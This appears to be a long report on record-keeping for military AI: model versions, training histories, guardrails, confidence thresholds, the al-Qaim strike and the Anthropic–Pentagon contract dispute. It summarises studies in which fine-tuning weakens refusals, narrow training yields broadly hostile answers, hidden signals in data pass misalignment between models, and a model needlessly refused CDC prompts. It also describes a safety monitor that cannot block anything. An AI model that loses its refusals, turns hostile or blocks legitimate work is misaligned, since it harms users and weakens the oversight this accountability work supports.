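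Drones and ground stations in the field may run different versions of a model because they don't all update at once, especially with poor connections. Headquarters may have ordered version 3.3 everywhere while one station still runs 3.1. A central list shows what each device should be running, so evidence of what actually ran has to come from the hash the device itself computes. If that hash is missing, a reviewer can run the frame through every version in the fleet at the time and compare the results with the logged score. This may identify the version if the logged score is precise and the versions score the frame differently.

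The entry also has to survive the loss of the device. A computer normally holds new data in memory for a moment before writing it to disk, so a crash before then erases it. On a desktop-class chip, Beshane's prototype handled about 27,000 signed records a second when it didn't wait for the disk, and about 242 when it did. The typical delay rose from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. At one entry per frame, the slower rate would still keep up with a 30-frame-per-second camera, and an analyst wouldn't notice the delay. But a record on a drone's disk is lost if nobody recovers the drone, so the drone needs to transmit entries whenever its connection allows.

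**Hosted models.** An army that reaches a language model through a supplier's servers usually doesn't have the weights, so it can't hash them. It can record the supplier's name for the model, but the supplier may change what runs under that name. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026), a study of a multi-stage language-model system, warns that its results might not recur for this reason. Switching suppliers is a much larger change. A prompt that Claude answered inside Maven in 2025 would now go to another company's model.

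If the model has changed, running the prompt again shows how today's model responds, which may be quite different from how the earlier one did. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), which describes an open-source recorder for AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with software tools), calls such a rerun "a new experiment, not a reproduction". A reviewer can still test the surrounding software by feeding it the model's recorded answers. That could reveal, for instance, that the targeting platform had changed the model's "possible truck" to "truck".

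The supplier could make a true replay possible by keeping old versions. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* suggests that suppliers publish signed references to their logs, with hashes of the models, so that others can check a version without receiving the weights. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* proposes that the state, rather than the supplier, control the point at which an analysis becomes an operational decision, with full logs for later investigation. Those logs would show what the model answered, but investigators would still need the supplier's cooperation to identify the weights.

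Many language models choose among likely words partly at random, so the same input can produce different answers even when nothing else has changed. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random choices, helps but doesn't guarantee the same answer. Khatchadourian examined 2,957 recorded runs of agents on two invented financial tasks. The share of cases in which every run reached the same decision ranged from 64% to 100%, depending on the model and task. One agent repeated its decision in 84% of cases but used the same tools in the same order in only 26%. In one of its cases, all three runs reached the same decision, but only the first also tried to alert a human.

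These percentages depend on how often someone repeats the test. Khatchadourian gives the example of a model that returns one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. The chance that all runs agree is 0.9³ + 0.1³, or 73%, for three runs, but only about 43% for eight. Three matching replays are therefore weak evidence that a model is consistent.

Replaying such a model can at most show how common an answer is. If the model describes the vehicle as a delivery van in 97 of 100 replays and as an army truck in three, the logged answer "army truck" was possible but unusual. The replays can't show why the model gave that answer on the day, and the saved text remains the only record of what the analyst read.

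### How far the logging designs have been tested

Researchers have shown that the basic mechanisms work, mostly in small prototypes built for civilian tasks. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* comes with a small software library that implements part of its design. The paper leaves the study of how auditors would use such a trail to future work, and it cautions that a sequence of events doesn't establish what caused what.

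In *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026), a hash-chained log detected every alteration in 2,000 randomised trials and added only tens of microseconds per event. The detection result follows almost automatically from how a hash chain works. An insider who can rewrite the entire log would be a harder test.

*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* estimates from other systems' results that a hash chain with full records can log 3 to 13 entries a second per worker process. That is too slow for one entry per video frame, though the paper calls the estimate conservative. Beshane measured a far higher rate, but with smaller records and a simple rule check instead of a model.

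The most useful result for investigators may come from finance. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) had a language model audit 44 runs using three versions of their records. When the files were organised by stage and linked, the auditor found all the requested evidence, and all 44 decisions could be replayed. It found 43% of the evidence when the same files were unorganised and 28% when it had only the final files, and no decision could be replayed in either case. The replays reused the audited AI's saved proposals, so they tested the records, not whether the AI would make the same proposals again.

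NovaFabric has over 16,000 automated software tests, but Seyedkazemi Ardebili reports no new experiments on the current release. By default, if the recorder fails, the agent carries on without it. A commander under fire would probably want a detector to do the same, but a strike could then follow from an output that nobody can trace. A compromise would be to let the detector continue, warn the operator and mark the gap in the log.

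Common standards are still in preparation. According to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), a draft European standard on AI logging, prEN 18229-1, was open for public comment until 20 August 2026. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so the standard would affect armies mainly through suppliers that also sell to civilians.

### The strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

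On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response to a deadly drone attack on a US base in Jordan. One strike hit a parked car in al-Qaim, Iraq, and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing nearby. Later that month Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), told Bloomberg that Project Maven's algorithms had helped identify that night's targets. The US military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi by mistake. It sent his family a condolence letter, dated January 2025, that didn't describe the circumstances.

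Airwars and The Independent asked CENTCOM whether AI was the source of the error, and published the answers on 10 March 2026. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a spokesperson first replied that an internal investigation had followed the strike and that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said, "We have no way of knowing whether this strike is one of the 85" that Moore had described. The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026) quotes only the second of these answers, along with CENTCOM's assurance that it had found no errors in the analysts' vetting or the estimate of collateral damage. Neither article dates the individual replies.

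Both answers could be true, although Airwars describes them as an apparent contradiction. Investigators who never asked about software would find no indication of AI. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US civilian-harm assessments and reports that they have not covered the technology behind the choice of target. Alternatively, the second answer may have meant only that CENTCOM couldn't match this strike to Moore's count. In that case, CENTCOM still couldn't connect a strike it had investigated with its own list of targets from the same night.

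Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law, told The Independent that the second answer implied the military wasn't keeping a record of its targeting assessments. Her inference is plausible but unproven, since there may be classified records that the spokesperson didn't consult.

The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) reports that in 2025 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which had taken over Project Maven, said the agency had created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. A label like that on the al-Qaim target file could have shown that AI was involved, but not which model or version. CENTCOM could have looked up the model and version if log entries had been filed under each strike's reference number. Finding no entry would have supported CENTCOM's first answer only if the system logged every output and made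 any gaps visible.

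## Recording training and fine-tuning history

The hash in log entry 48,211 ties the output to version 3.2 of the truck detector. To find out how the developers made that version and what the model lost in the process, an investigator also needs the training history, a record of the model the developers started from and every later round of training.

### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold what the model learned earlier, and the basic procedure includes no check for damage to those skills. Developers can try to protect the skills by mixing in old training examples or freezing some of the weights, but how well this works varies between models.

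Since nobody can tell from the weights what a training run damaged, an investigator has to compare the model's test results before and after each run and examine what went into it. If version 3.2 makes a mistake that version 3.1 didn't, and a single run separates them, the cause is probably in that run's data or settings.

Recording only the most recent training run isn't enough, because later training may not cancel the effects of earlier training. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), a model that had learned harmful behaviour in one run kept some of it after a further, harmless run. In one example, an AI judge's misalignment score for the model's answer fell only from 95 to 55.

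### What to record for each run

The table gives invented entries for the detector's base model (the public model its developers started from) and for the run that turned version 3.1 into 3.2. A full history would also have an entry for every run in between.

| Item | Base model | Run from 3.1 to 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Public detector B, release 2, from its developer's website | Version 3.1 |
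| Data version and origin | Everyday photographs; full list not disclosed | Winter set W1: 12,000 drone frames from an army training area in open country, January and February 2025 |
| Labels | 80 object types; labellers not disclosed | Six contractor staff; rule: any large vehicle in the training area is a military truck |
| Training settings | Not disclosed | Code version 212, 10 passes through the data, learning rate 0.0001, seed 7, no frozen weights |
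| Reason | Fast enough for a drone's chip | Units complained that 3.1 missed trucks in snow |
| Tests before and after | Supplier's published scores | Desert test: 90% of trucks found and 2% of civilian vehicles wrongly flagged, for both versions |
| Known losses | Weak on small objects seen from above | None found in the desert test |
| Approval | Chief engineer, for further training only | Chief engineer, 3 November 2025, no conditions |

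Software can collect much of this automatically. The small library that accompanies *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* logs the settings and latest scores as training runs, and registers each dataset with its version, origin, row count and preprocessing. People have to enter the rest. The paper also recommends recording the uses that the developers ruled out when they chose the base model. If someone waives a normal check, the record should include who waived it, why, and how long or for which uses the waiver applies.

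The base model's entry will often have gaps. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that the data AI systems learn from sets them apart from other software. They point out that commercial models often learn from personal information that suppliers scrape from public sources or buy from data brokers. A military that fine-tunes such a model can't list all the data the model learned from, but recording the missing data as "Not disclosed" is more useful than leaving the entry blank.

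An entry of "none found" for performance losses is useful only if it also names the test. The developers tested for losses only in the desert, so the entry doesn't show whether performance fell elsewhere.

### Skills a model can lose

Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment closest to the truck detector case in *Losing the name before the box*. They took detectors that had learned to find many everyday objects and fine-tuned them on narrow tasks. One typical task used 247 labelled images showing 22 types of object. They then measured how many objects of types not included in the new task each detector still put a box around.

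Across four detector designs and three kinds of task, accuracy on the new task rose, but coverage of other objects fell by 5 to 63 percentage points under a strict standard for how well the box had to fit. Coverage by the OWLv2 detector fell from 90% to 38% under that standard and from 98% to 78% under a looser one.

A test of the new task could not have revealed this loss, because it contains none of the other objects. Two ways of fine-tuning reached identical accuracy on the new task but differed by 11 points in coverage. One extra test on objects the original model knew was enough to expose the loss. Bui and colleagues also recovered some of the coverage by blending a quarter of the original model back in, which a developer can do only if the original weights still exist.

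Such losses aren't inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting* (2025) reports that a YOLOv8 detector learned to recognise fruit with no measurable loss on its original task. But the final model kept its original output layer alongside the new one, and a developer replacing an old detector might not do that.

Results for language models vary just as widely. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that fine-tuning for particular tasks cut scores for general abilities by an average of 33.2 percentage points. One model acknowledged 99.6% of the questions that weren't about food before it was tuned to answer questions about nutrition, and 10.7% afterward. A military equivalent might be a model that describes a vehicle when an analyst shows it an empty field.

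*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2025) found mostly low to moderate forgetting across almost 30 combinations of model and training. The study covered widely used models, many of them trained by large developers for broad use, so its results may be a poor guide to a small team's narrow fine-tune.

Their method is useful for any model trail. They counted every question that a model answered correctly before training and wrongly afterwards, because gains elsewhere can hide such losses in an average. They also corrected for guessing. A model that guessed at random on true-or-false questions before and after training would appear to forget 25% of them, since the chance of a right guess followed by a wrong one is 0.5 × 0.5.

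A negative flip is a case that a model got right before an update and gets wrong after it. In one experiment in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025), a new image classifier had an error rate of 22.3% on the categories its predecessor already knew, down from 25.6%. Yet 6.1% of the images were negative flips, so about 9.4% must have changed from wrong to right. Developers can't easily predict which cases will flip. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for warning signs in language models and found none that worked everywhere. The history should therefore keep the result for each test item as well as the average.

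### Changes in a language model's behaviour

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later training on harmless data can weaken those refusals. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on five ordinary datasets, producing 138 versions, and tested each version on 288 harmful requests (*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*). The compliance rate rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 versions. The highest rate was 92%, up from 24% before fine-tuning. General instruction data weakened refusals much more often than maths problems or medical questions did.

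Cao and colleagues also repeated each run with different seeds, which changes only the random choices made during training. Compliance with harmful requests differed by up to 26 points between otherwise identical runs. A good safety result therefore applies only to the weights that were tested. If a developer repeats the run, even with the same data, the new model needs its own test.

The models' internal states still separated harmful requests from harmless ones in all 138 versions, but the weakened models refused less often. A developer who checked only whether a model could recognise a harmful request might miss the drop in refusals.

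*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup produced surprisingly different safety results. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) later found that conclusions could also change with the safety test and with the judge that scored the answers. Fine-tuned models sometimes produced incoherent text, which automated judges scored unreliably. The history should therefore give the name and version of the test and the judge behind each safety score.

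A record of how fine-tuning changed a model also needs an estimate of the noise in the measurement. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a "null test", which compares two samples of answers from the same model. If those samples differ by four points, a four-point difference after fine-tuning is weak evidence that the model has changed.

**Narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour.** In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. When asked a set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

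Models trained on secure code didn't show the effect, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it, for instance for teaching. Because the insecure code was identical with or without the request, investigators couldn't explain the difference from an archive of the answers alone. Developers need to keep the whole training example, including the request. The misbehaviour was also more frequent when test questions resembled the training data in format, so a standard set of questions may understate it.

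Researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread in this way, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). That benchmark compares each fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning and with a matching model trained on harmless data, which helps to separate new misbehaviour from old. Much of the training data in this research was deliberately bad, so the misbehaviour rates can't be applied to ordinary military data.

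Developers increasingly use one model to write training data for another, and this data can pass on the first model's traits. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) had a misaligned model produce only sequences of numbers, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A second model trained on those sequences gave misaligned answers in about 10% of cases, roughly ten times the rate of the comparison models. The transfer happened only when the two models had the same or closely matched base models. A reviewer could read every line of such data and find nothing wrong, so the history should name the model that wrote the data and that model's base.

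### EdgeRunner 20B, a language model tuned for military use

Developers of military models seldom publish their training histories. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the company EdgeRunner AI, is a partial exception. It describes a model that can run on a laptop without a network connection. The company fine-tuned OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on 1.6 million records, mostly questions and answers that other language models had written from military documents. It did more than 40 full training runs and published the main settings for nine of the configurations it tried.

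The company compared EdgeRunner 20B with GPT-5 on four military subjects, including combat medicine and cyber operations, at three levels of reasoning effort. EdgeRunner 20B matched or beat GPT-5 in 10 of the 12 comparisons. The questions tested military knowledge, such as doctrine and procedures, so the results don't show whether the model could help identify a target.

The company also checked for lost skills, using six general tests at the same three effort levels. Only one of the 18 comparisons showed a statistically significant loss, in school maths at low effort, where errors rose by about 29%. At the usual 5% cut-off, chance alone would produce about one significant difference in 18. Errors on a school science test rose by a similar 28% at medium effort, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out chance, so "no significant loss" can mean that a test was too small to detect one.

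The company keeps its military test sets secret, so outsiders can't check those results directly, although US service members and civil servants may request an audit. When the paper appeared, the company was still preparing tests of how often the model refuses requests. Given what Cao and colleagues found, a military buyer would want refusal results from before and after the fine-tuning.

### Retraining on battlefield data in Ukraine

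Ukraine trains AI on an unusually large supply of combat footage. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the country's defence minister confirmed that Ukraine was using battlefield data to train targeting models in Delta, its command-and-control system. The Avengers AI Labs platform holds millions of images of tanks, artillery, infantry and drones, from thousands of cameras and infrared sensors. According to defence ministry figures cited in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026), systems trained on this data analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help to identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time.

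Combat footage shows things that a peacetime collection may lack, such as smoke, camouflage, damaged vehicles, the effects of poor video links and the equipment the enemy is using now. Training on it should help a detector in similar fighting. The 70% figure suggests that the software finds many targets, but it doesn't measure how often the software flags things that aren't targets.

The labels are a weak point because an army may save time by taking them from strike reports instead of paying analysts to examine every frame afresh. Suppose a detector identifies a bus as a truck, a strike destroys it, and the report lists one truck destroyed. If the frame then enters the training set labeled as a truck, the next version of the model is trained on the mistake. No experiment appears to have measured this with real strike records, and Ukraine may well label its data differently, but the steps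 are simple enough that the risk should be taken seriously.

The same labels can also make test scores misleading. Küsters and Conradie cite an estimate by Jessica Dorsey, the international lawyer, that only around 90% of AI-identified targets in Gaza were legitimate. If the same share applied to 1,000 vehicles that strike reports list as military trucks, 100 of them would be civilian. A detector that recognised every vehicle correctly would match only 900 of the labels and score 90%, so developers would instead choose one that had learned to repeat all the labelling mistakes and scored 100%.

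Strike reports also leave out the trucks that nobody noticed and the civilian vehicles that analysts correctly left alone. A detector trained only on struck vehicles would have few ordinary buses in its training data. Corrections may also come late. The US military's condolence letter to Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi's family was dated 11 months after the strike that killed him, long enough for a developer to release several new versions of a model.

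The training history should record each label's source, whether the labeller had seen the model's flag before labelling, and whether anyone has disputed the related strike. It should also list which model versions were trained on each frame. If an inquiry later finds that a vehicle labelled "truck" was a bus, the developers can correct the label and identify the models trained on it.

Recording training history is harder when the data belongs to someone else. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*, reports that up to 12 British companies may train models on the data, but only inside Ukraine's protected system. A company can then record little more than which version of the dataset it used, so an investigator would depend on Ukraine having kept that version unchanged.

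### How version 3.2 came to flag buses

The truck detector's developers made version 3.2 because units had complained about how the detector worked in snow. They trained 3.1 further on the 12,000 winter frames, ran their usual desert test and released the result without testing it in snow. A commander who heard that 3.2 had "winter training" might reasonably have assumed that it had passed a snow test. The frames also came from open country, so the model had still not been trained on towns full of delivery vans.

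After the strike, an inquiry runs both versions on winter frames that neither had trained on. Of 200 military trucks in snow, version 3.1 detects 110 and version 3.2 detects 160, so the retraining did what the units had asked for. But the number of buses wrongly flagged also rises, from 4 in 100 with version 3.1 to 22 in 100 with version 3.2.

There had been a warning in the desert test, which included 1,000 civilian vehicles:

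| Civilian vehicles in the desert test | Number | Wrongly flagged by 3.1 | Wrongly flagged by 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buses | 40 | 2 (5%) | 10 (25%) |
| Other vehicles | 960 | 18 (1.9%) | 10 (1.0%) |
| All | 1,000 | 20 (2%) | 20 (2%) |

The test report gave only the bottom row, the overall error rate. That rate stayed at 2% because version 3.2 made eight more mistakes with buses and eight fewer with everything else. The entry "None found" under known losses accurately summarized the report, but it didn't show the added mistakes with buses. A release note saying "better in snow" would also have been true, and it would have left out the same information.

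Anyone who sorts the stored per-vehicle results by type will see the problem immediately. Nobody had documented the bus errors, so they weren't a known limitation, but the developers had the data to find them, and an inquiry could fairly ask why they didn't look.

The labelling rule may explain why 3.2 confused buses with military trucks. The rule was to label any large vehicle in the training area as a military truck. The frames show that ordinary buses had brought soldiers there, so the labellers marked those buses as trucks. Without the rule and the frames, an investigator would know that 3.2 confused the two but could only guess why.

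To test this explanation, the developers can correct the bus labels and repeat the run from the archived 3.1 with the recorded settings. They should use several seeds, because a single run might improve by luck. If the extra bus errors disappear each time, the labels very probably caused them.

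## Recording guardrails and who may change them

The truck detector's manifest lists its guardrails as "Rule set 7". The rule file won't show whether the rules suited the town, who could have changed them, or which limits people had set outside the software.

### Five kinds of guardrail

| Guardrail | What it can stop | What it can't stop | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour trained into the model | Harmful requests, even in wording nobody foresaw | Every such request; later fine-tuning may also weaken it | Hash of the weights, and refusal results for those exact weights |
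| Separate filter on input or output | Content its developers built it to recognise, whichever model is behind it | Misuse of an output that has passed the filter | Version, cut-off, and whether it blocks, warns or only records |
| Programmed limit (no-strike list, area, hours, target class) | Anything that matches the rule | Anything missing from the rule or list | The full rule and list, with the date of the list's contents |
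| Required human approval | Attacks that look wrong for reasons nobody wrote into software | Errors the approver has no time or information to notice | Who must approve, what they must see, and who may stand in for them |
| Contract term | Uses a customer forgoes to avoid a breach | An output or a strike as it happens | The signed text, every amendment, and any policy it cites |

The record should also name an owner for each guardrail and give test results for missed blocks, where the guardrail fails to stop something it should have stopped, and needless blocks, where it stops something legitimate. The figure for missed blocks means little alone, because a filter that blocked everything would have none. Needless blocks can also make a system less safe, because operators who keep running into them will want the guardrail turned off.

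Trained behaviour and filters are easy to confuse because a user may see a refusal either way. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes both for Anthropic's model Claude. The commercial version is trained to behave safely, and separate safeguards look for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has only a limited monitor, which stores a risk score for each prompt but can't block anything. Anthropic can't see the scores. Someone reading the log entry "safety monitor running" couldn't tell whether the monitor was able to intervene.

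The order also describes how, in 2025, the commercial model needlessly refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A refusal that makes sense for the general public may be a mistake for a disease agency, so testers should state in their report which users they had in mind.

An image detector normally has no trained refusals. It may have learned to recognise protected emblems such as the red cross, but that ability needs its own tests. Units can also test human approval by mixing known civilian vehicles into an exercise, then counting how many the approvers accept as targets and how many military trucks they reject.

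### A no-strike check that worked

Rule set 7 includes a no-strike check, which withholds a flag if the vehicle is within 200 metres of a listed site, such as a school or hospital. The rule set contains its own copy of the list, which is why the manifest gives "None" under connected databases. Headquarters exported that copy on 12 January 2024, and the unit has carried it over into each new rule set since.

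The developers tested the check with 500 positions inside the protected zones and 500 outside. It blocked every position inside the zones and none outside. On 14 January 2026 it let through a flag on a vehicle 60 metres from a clinic that had opened in March 2025, because the nearest site on the list was 640 metres away.

The software did what its developers intended, but they had taken the test positions from the list itself, so the test couldn't have shown that the list was out of date. After the strike, the inquiry finds 40 protected sites in use in the town, of which the list contains 31. The check therefore missed 9 of the 40 sites in use, or 22.5%. The list also includes four sites that have closed, and the check would needlessly block flags near them.

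A usable entry for this strike would be "No-strike check, rule set 7, list of 12 January 2024, radius 200 m, nearest site 640 m, flag shown". Anyone reading it can see that the list was old, and an analyst might have spotted the date before the strike if the same line had been on the screen. The entry "Guardrails were on" would be true but useless, because it would be equally true of a check with a current list, a check with a 20-metre radius, or a monitor that only stores scores.

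The record should name separate owners for the rule and the list. The developers can maintain the code, but only intelligence staff can know that a clinic has opened. If the manifest names only the developers, there may be no one responsible for the list.

### Changes, waivers and shutdowns

A change alters a guardrail until someone alters it again. A waiver suspends it for a stated case or period. In a shutdown it stops running, whether because somebody switched it off or because the software crashed. The manifest won't reveal all of these, since waiving a procedure leaves every file and hash as it was. A separate log should therefore record each one with its time and approver. These are the truck detector's entries for the days before the strike:

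| Start (UTC) | End (UTC) | Event | Reason | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January 2026, 15:10 | Open | Change: rule set 6 to 7; no-strike radius cut from 300 to 200 metres | Complaints about needless blocks | Operations officer |
| 13 January, 18:00 | 15 January, 18:00 | Waiver: no second analyst needed to confirm a flag | Staff shortage | Battalion commander |
| 14 January, 03:12 | 14 January, 03:40 | Shutdown: no-strike check on ground station 7; system held all flags | Software crash | None; duty officer told at 03:15 |

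When the detector flagged the vehicle at 09:42 on 14 January, the no-strike check was running again, but a waiver had removed the requirement for a second analyst's opinion. A second analyst might also have missed the clinic. Still, investigators who didn't know about the waiver would wrongly assume that two people had reviewed the detection.

The shutdown entry includes what happened to the flags during the shutdown. Some systems hold outputs when a guardrail fails and others let them through, so the rule set should specify which the system does.

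Commanders need to be able to waive some limits quickly. Waivers are safer if the person requesting one can't also approve it, and if they expire automatically. A small unit under fire may not be able to separate these roles, but the log should at least show that one person did both.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

When a contract term sets the limit, two organisations share control of it and may disagree about who has final authority. Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had such a disagreement.

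The department had been using Claude under a usage policy looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for instance, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the district court, this was "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic could neither enforce it technically nor see how the department used the model. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all the restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but the two prohibitions.

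The department argued that military decisions belong to the commander-in-chief and the armed forces, within the law, and that no supplier should be able to veto them. It also denied wanting to do what Anthropic feared. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, told the public in remarks carried by the radio station WFMD that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, warned in a memo of 2 March 2026 that a model is a black box, and that a hostile supplier could disable it or change its behaviour during a war. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for a think tank that backs the government's position, Thayer (2026) stresses the uncertainty that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on. A commander might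 reasonably worry about that even if the supplier never used its control.

**Anthropic's reasons.** Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Michael that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address, so a promise to stay within the law wouldn't protect people enough. The company held that giving up these limits would betray the purpose it was founded for. It accepted that the department makes the military decisions, said it had never objected to a particular operation, and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

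One disagreement was about who could grant exceptions. Michael said that in a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a prohibition. He described this as a demand for an approval role in operations. The court described it as an offer to permit exceptions, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other operational role. Both descriptions could fit the same conversation, and a written procedure would have left less to argue about if it had named who could grant an exception, how fast they had to answer, and which rule applied until they did.

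The evidence in court also weighed against the fear that Anthropic could interfere with its models during a war. Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model it has delivered. It can only train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before use. The government later stressed a different risk, that Anthropic might secretly alter a model's behaviour before delivery. Testing may catch such a change but can't rule one out.

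### The designation and the two rulings

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as Defense. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and barred military contractors from any business with the company.

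Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that the designation under one of the statutes was illegal. She noted that on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. She also said the department could choose any AI supplier it liked.

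The federal appeals court in Washington gave more weight to the government's judgement. In April it refused to suspend the designation under the other statute while the case continued, citing the active military conflict. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas said of the model at the May hearing, "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work." On 25 September the court upheld that designation two to one. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas, writing for the majority, found that the department had sufficient grounds to treat continued integration of Claude as a national security risk.

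Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation will stand unless the full court also reverses the ruling that upheld it.

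### What OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified use on 27 February. The contract extracts in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) permit use for "all lawful purposes", but bar the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. An amendment of 2 March added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

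OpenAI argues that its limits are easier to enforce than Anthropic's were. Its models run only in the cloud, it operates and updates its own filters, and its security-cleared staff stay involved. This gives the company technical means to detect or block a prohibited use, whereas Anthropic had only a contract. But the public can't check how well this works, as The Intercept (2026) objected. OpenAI can also change what the system blocks by updating a filter.

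The weapons clause also depends on policy outside the contract. OpenAI says today's standards will continue to apply even if the policy changes. The published text cites the 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09 for its testing requirements, but the clause on human control refers to "Department policy" without giving a date. An investigator would therefore need both the directive in force when the parties signed and the one in force on the day of the strike.

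Google signed a classified agreement with the Pentagon in April. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI kept "full discretion" over its own. CGTN (2026), citing The Information, quotes a clause under which the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The contract gives Google no veto over lawful operational decisions.

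Less is known about xAI. According to Tom's Hardware, xAI has given the Pentagon broad classified access, as OpenAI and Google have. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, many of them heavily redacted. In September The Intercept was still waiting for xAI's classified contract, so outsiders couldn't compare its limits with the other companies'.

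### One model under several sets of limits

A supplier can set different limits on the same base model for different customers, either by fine-tuning a separate version for each or by putting different filters and contract terms around identical weights. In 2025 the CDC and the Defense Department were both using Claude, but the CDC's version refused some of the agency's prompts, and the monitor on the department's version couldn't block anything. A log entry that names only "Claude" omits that difference, and so does a hash of the weights if the difference is in the filters or contract terms. The record needs to include the customer's edition of the model, the filter versions and settings, and the contract terms in force at the time.

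Even the signed terms can be hard to establish. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document, version P00003, in which the Pentagon sought a model with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept obtained the document through a records request that excluded drafts. OpenAI says that the document was a draft, that the company rejected the wording and that the signed contract doesn't include it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, but hours later told The Intercept to disregard that answer.

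If a model answered a request that its commercial version would have refused, the contract's wording would help investigators determine whether the guardrail had failed or the customer had ordered a model with fewer refusals. If both parties had stored a hash of the signed contract, they could check within minutes whether P00003 was the text they signed.

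## Setting and recording confidence thresholds

A unit can change what the truck detector shows by moving the threshold, without changing the model's weights or guardrails. Log entry 48,211 gives the vehicle in the snowy town a score of 0.8127, barely above the threshold of 0.80. Investigators will want to know how reliable a score of 0.81 was in that town and why the unit chose 0.80.

### How a score arises

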